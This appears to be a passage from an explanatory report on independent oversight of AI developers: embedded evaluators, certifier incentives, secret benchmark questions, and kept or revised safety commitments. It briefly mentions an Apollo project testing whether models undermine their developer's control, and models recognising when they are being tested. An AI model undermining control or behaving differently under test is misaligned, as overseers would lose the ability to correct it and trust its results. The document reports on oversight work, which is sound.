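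A developer can't produce these figures from its own models alone. Someone has to run the same tests on many companies' models and repeat them as models improve. An organisation that runs a leaderboard could do this fairly cheaply. A developer could also easily misuse the rule by choosing a capability index on which its new model had barely improved, and so credit almost the whole gain to safety.

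### Letting outsiders in

All these rules still depend on developers to report honestly. In October 2026, Anthropic began giving staff of the nonprofit METR access to its offices and internal systems, as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). A month later, OpenAI described agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (which analyses the behaviour of AI systems) and Goodfire (which studies their inner workings). The terms differ:

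| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Access | "Employee-like", with company equipment and internal tools for six people | Within limits agreed with each assessor |
| Scope | Broad, including safety practices, incidents and training | Narrower projects, such as a review of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Length | Ongoing | Pilots, including one of six weeks and one of four months |
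| Redaction | Anthropic can remove some sensitive information | OpenAI can remove confidential information |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | OpenAI can ask for a delay |

Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, emphasises the lack of a veto, while EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) points to the power to redact. In Apollo Research's four-month project at OpenAI, six people will investigate whether models try to undermine the company's control over them or their successors, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project to check how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception and manipulation.

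OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the pilot falls short of the promise but praises the choice of assessors and notes that nobody had forced OpenAI to run it. One advantage of OpenAI's arrangement is that, with four organisations involved, the public depends less on the judgement and goodwill of any one of them.

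Apollo Research argues for this kind of access in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Outsiders have usually tested only the finished model, shortly before release. By then, staff may have been using it for months, and a misaligned model could already have done damage inside the company. Outsiders who see only the model also can't check whether the company monitors all its uses. The argument is sound, but Apollo Research has an interest in it because it was already working to become an embedded evaluator.

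METR's reviews of Anthropic show that an outsider can reveal uncertainty missing from a company's public claims. Anthropic told the public in August 2026 that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR saw a less certain private version of the report. The central estimate in that version was just below two, and Anthropic considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement may have been accurate, but most readers would have inferred a smaller speed-up from it.

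METR also publicly disagreed with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. After an earlier review, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise its public report, and METR published both versions of its own review with a list of the differences. Outside review can therefore produce unwelcome findings, and probably corrections too.

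Readers can't check most of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up rivals. METR had the right to state that redactions had occurred and whether its conclusions depended on the redacted material, so readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing.

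The amount of redaction seems to depend on the subject. Earlier in the year, METR examined the risk of misaligned AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions marked in the text. Competitors gain more from knowing how fast a company's research is going than from knowing how its agents misbehave. Redaction may therefore be a smaller problem for most safety scores than it was for METR's study of research speed.

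Some critics doubt that METR is independent. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) points out that METR discloses strong social ties between some of its staff and employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. An accountant with such ties to a client might have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges adds that METR is understaffed and that Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time.

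Gyges wrote this in September, before METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic. That disagreement is some evidence that METR can publish findings the company won't like. The point about access is stronger. Anthropic's criteria for independence rule out evaluators who own shares in the company, but an evaluator who takes no money from a developer may still hold back for fear of losing access. A law that guaranteed access would remove that fear.

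### Who pays the certifier?

Customers can't read hundreds of pages of evidence, and most will never meet an evaluator. Papakonstantinou and colleagues argue that a certificate could give customers a short, reliable verdict, as certificates already do in healthcare and computer security. They compare relying on a certificate to buying a car, where the buyer trusts safety standards and crash tests instead of the dealer's word, and regulators keep recording accidents after the car is on the road.

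Papakonstantinou and colleagues want the certificate to cover what happens to people, not just how a model scores. A certifier would need evidence that a hospital's AI system helps patients in practice, and would keep checking after the hospital started using it. This would avoid some weaknesses of benchmarks, such as models recognising when they are being tested. It would also be slower and more expensive, and the certifier would have to work out whether patients had improved because of the AI or for other reasons.

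If developers choose and pay their certifiers, certifiers have a reason to be lenient. Credit rating agencies had this problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when the banks that sold mortgage securities also paid for the ratings. Suppose a certifier earns $200,000 a year from a developer and expects to keep it as a client for five years. Failing the developer's product would cost the certifier $1 million. If it passes an unsafe product, there is a 5% chance that someone finds out, and the scandal would cost it $10 million in other business. The expected cost of leniency is $500,000, so passing the product is more profitable.

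A regulator could discourage lenient certification by re-examining a random sample of certified products. If that raised the chance of discovery to 20%, the expected cost of leniency would be $2 million, and certifiers would earn more by giving an honest verdict. Alternatively, all developers could pay into a common fund and a regulator could assign the certifiers, so that no certifier could win business by being lenient. Without some rule of this kind, customers might learn little more from certificates than from developers' own scores.

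### How much of a test should be public?

Esposito and Zhang point out that published questions are easier to train for, and *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) acknowledges that this also applies to safety benchmarks. MLCommons, the consortium of companies and researchers behind the AILuminate benchmark, still published all the questions in this early version, so outsiders could look for bad ones and rerun the test.

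Publication can also help criminals. MLCommons withheld the models' answers because some might contain dangerous information, such as the names of websites used by hackers. To publish the questions safely, it also left out specialist terms, which made the test less effective.

For later versions, MLCommons considered hiding a random share of the questions or certain types of question, or publishing them after a delay of perhaps six months. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) reports that AILuminate now has over 24,000 questions per language, divided into a public practice set and a private official set. It also explains that MLCommons discloses less of the jailbreak benchmark, keeping the attacks private because they would serve as a manual for attackers, but retaining the evidence for authorised auditors and trusted researchers to review.

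Having two sets of questions also makes cheating easier to detect. Suppose a model gets 96% on 1,000 public questions and 88% on 1,000 private ones. The standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.96 \times 0.04}{1000} + \frac{0.88 \times 0.12}{1000}} \approx 0.012$$

or about 1.2 points. A gap of 8 points is far too large to be luck. If the two sets are equally hard, the model has probably seen the public questions or others very like them. ISED recommends this sort of check but warns that developers can use published questions to generate similar ones for training, so evaluators may need to keep most of a test secret.

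Keeping questions secret also means outsiders can't tell whether the questions are fair, and the people who write them may have interests of their own. For example, the 2026 jailbreak paper has authors from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Nvidia. It is therefore important that auditors without ties to those companies can see the questions.

MLCommons also made rules for anyone who publishes a score on its benchmark. Developers can't train on the questions, and must retract a score if they discover they did. MLCommons discourages them from training a model to refuse whole topics to raise its score. If they change a model's safeguards or standing instructions, they can't keep advertising the old score. A similar rule on Chatbot Arena would have made Meta label the downloadable Llama 4 as untested. MLCommons can publicly correct false claims and permanently ban a model, even for an accidental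 violation. A ban would hurt a developer more if its customers expect to see an MLCommons score.

### Do companies keep voluntary promises?

Most of these rules are voluntary, so they will work only if developers follow them. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight promises to the White House, including to test their models for dangers and report the results. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides the promises into 30 items and scores each company on the public evidence that it kept them. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

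The companies did worst on protecting their model weights, the files a thief would need to copy a model. They averaged 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. But a zero means only that Wang and colleagues found no evidence, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its security. Only one of the eight promises was about public reporting. Some of the companies hardly develop models, and Apple had signed just five months before the search ended. The scores therefore don't measure how many promises the companies broke, but they do show that nobody could verify about half of what the companies had promised, because the White House never set up a way to check.

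The G7 countries set up a reporting scheme, the Hiroshima AI Process, in which organisations answer 39 questions about how they manage AI risks. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) examined the first 24 reports. These ranged from 9 to 60 pages, and some described particular models while others covered the whole company. Many organisations didn't separate what they were already doing from what they planned to do. The reports described safety tests but rarely included error rates or benchmark scores.

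Some of this was due to the questions, which often asked whether an organisation did something, not how or how well. Participants found the exercise useful for sorting out responsibilities internally, but fewer than half of the 17 organisations that had helped to develop the scheme submitted a report. A company can currently take part without publishing any safety results. Bogen and colleagues recommend adding more numbers and stating which parts of a report an outsider has audited.

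Companies can also change their promises after making them. Leading developers publish safety frameworks, which set out the tests they will run and the results that would make them add safeguards or hold back a model. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of these documents with the companies' own explanations of what had changed. The eight revisions that companies had explained contained 392 significant changes. The companies' explanations didn't mention 30% of these changes. For another 34%, they mentioned the general subject but not what had changed or in which direction.

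One of Google DeepMind's thresholds originally concerned AI that would speed up research substantially, "e.g. 2x". A later version dropped the number, although the company said in its announcement that it had "sharpened" its definitions. This change makes it much harder for outsiders to show that a model has crossed the threshold.

Zhu also found that 75% of changes to existing promises weakened or removed them, and that companies were less likely to explain these changes clearly than changes that strengthened a promise. The 75% excludes 173 new promises. With those included, slightly less than half of all changes weakened or removed a promise, so the frameworks didn't simply get weaker. Zhu coded the changes with help from Claude models and without a second human coder, and the models often disagreed about whether an explanation was clear or only partial. The 30% is therefore more reliable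 than the 64% from combining the two groups.

California and the EU require developers to explain revisions, but not to list every change. Zhu proposes requiring a full list, which developers could easily provide by publishing a marked-up copy of the old text. Anthropic has published marked-up copies for five of its seven revisions, but not for the largest. Zhu counted 86 significant changes in that revision and found that the company's explanation left out 27 of them.
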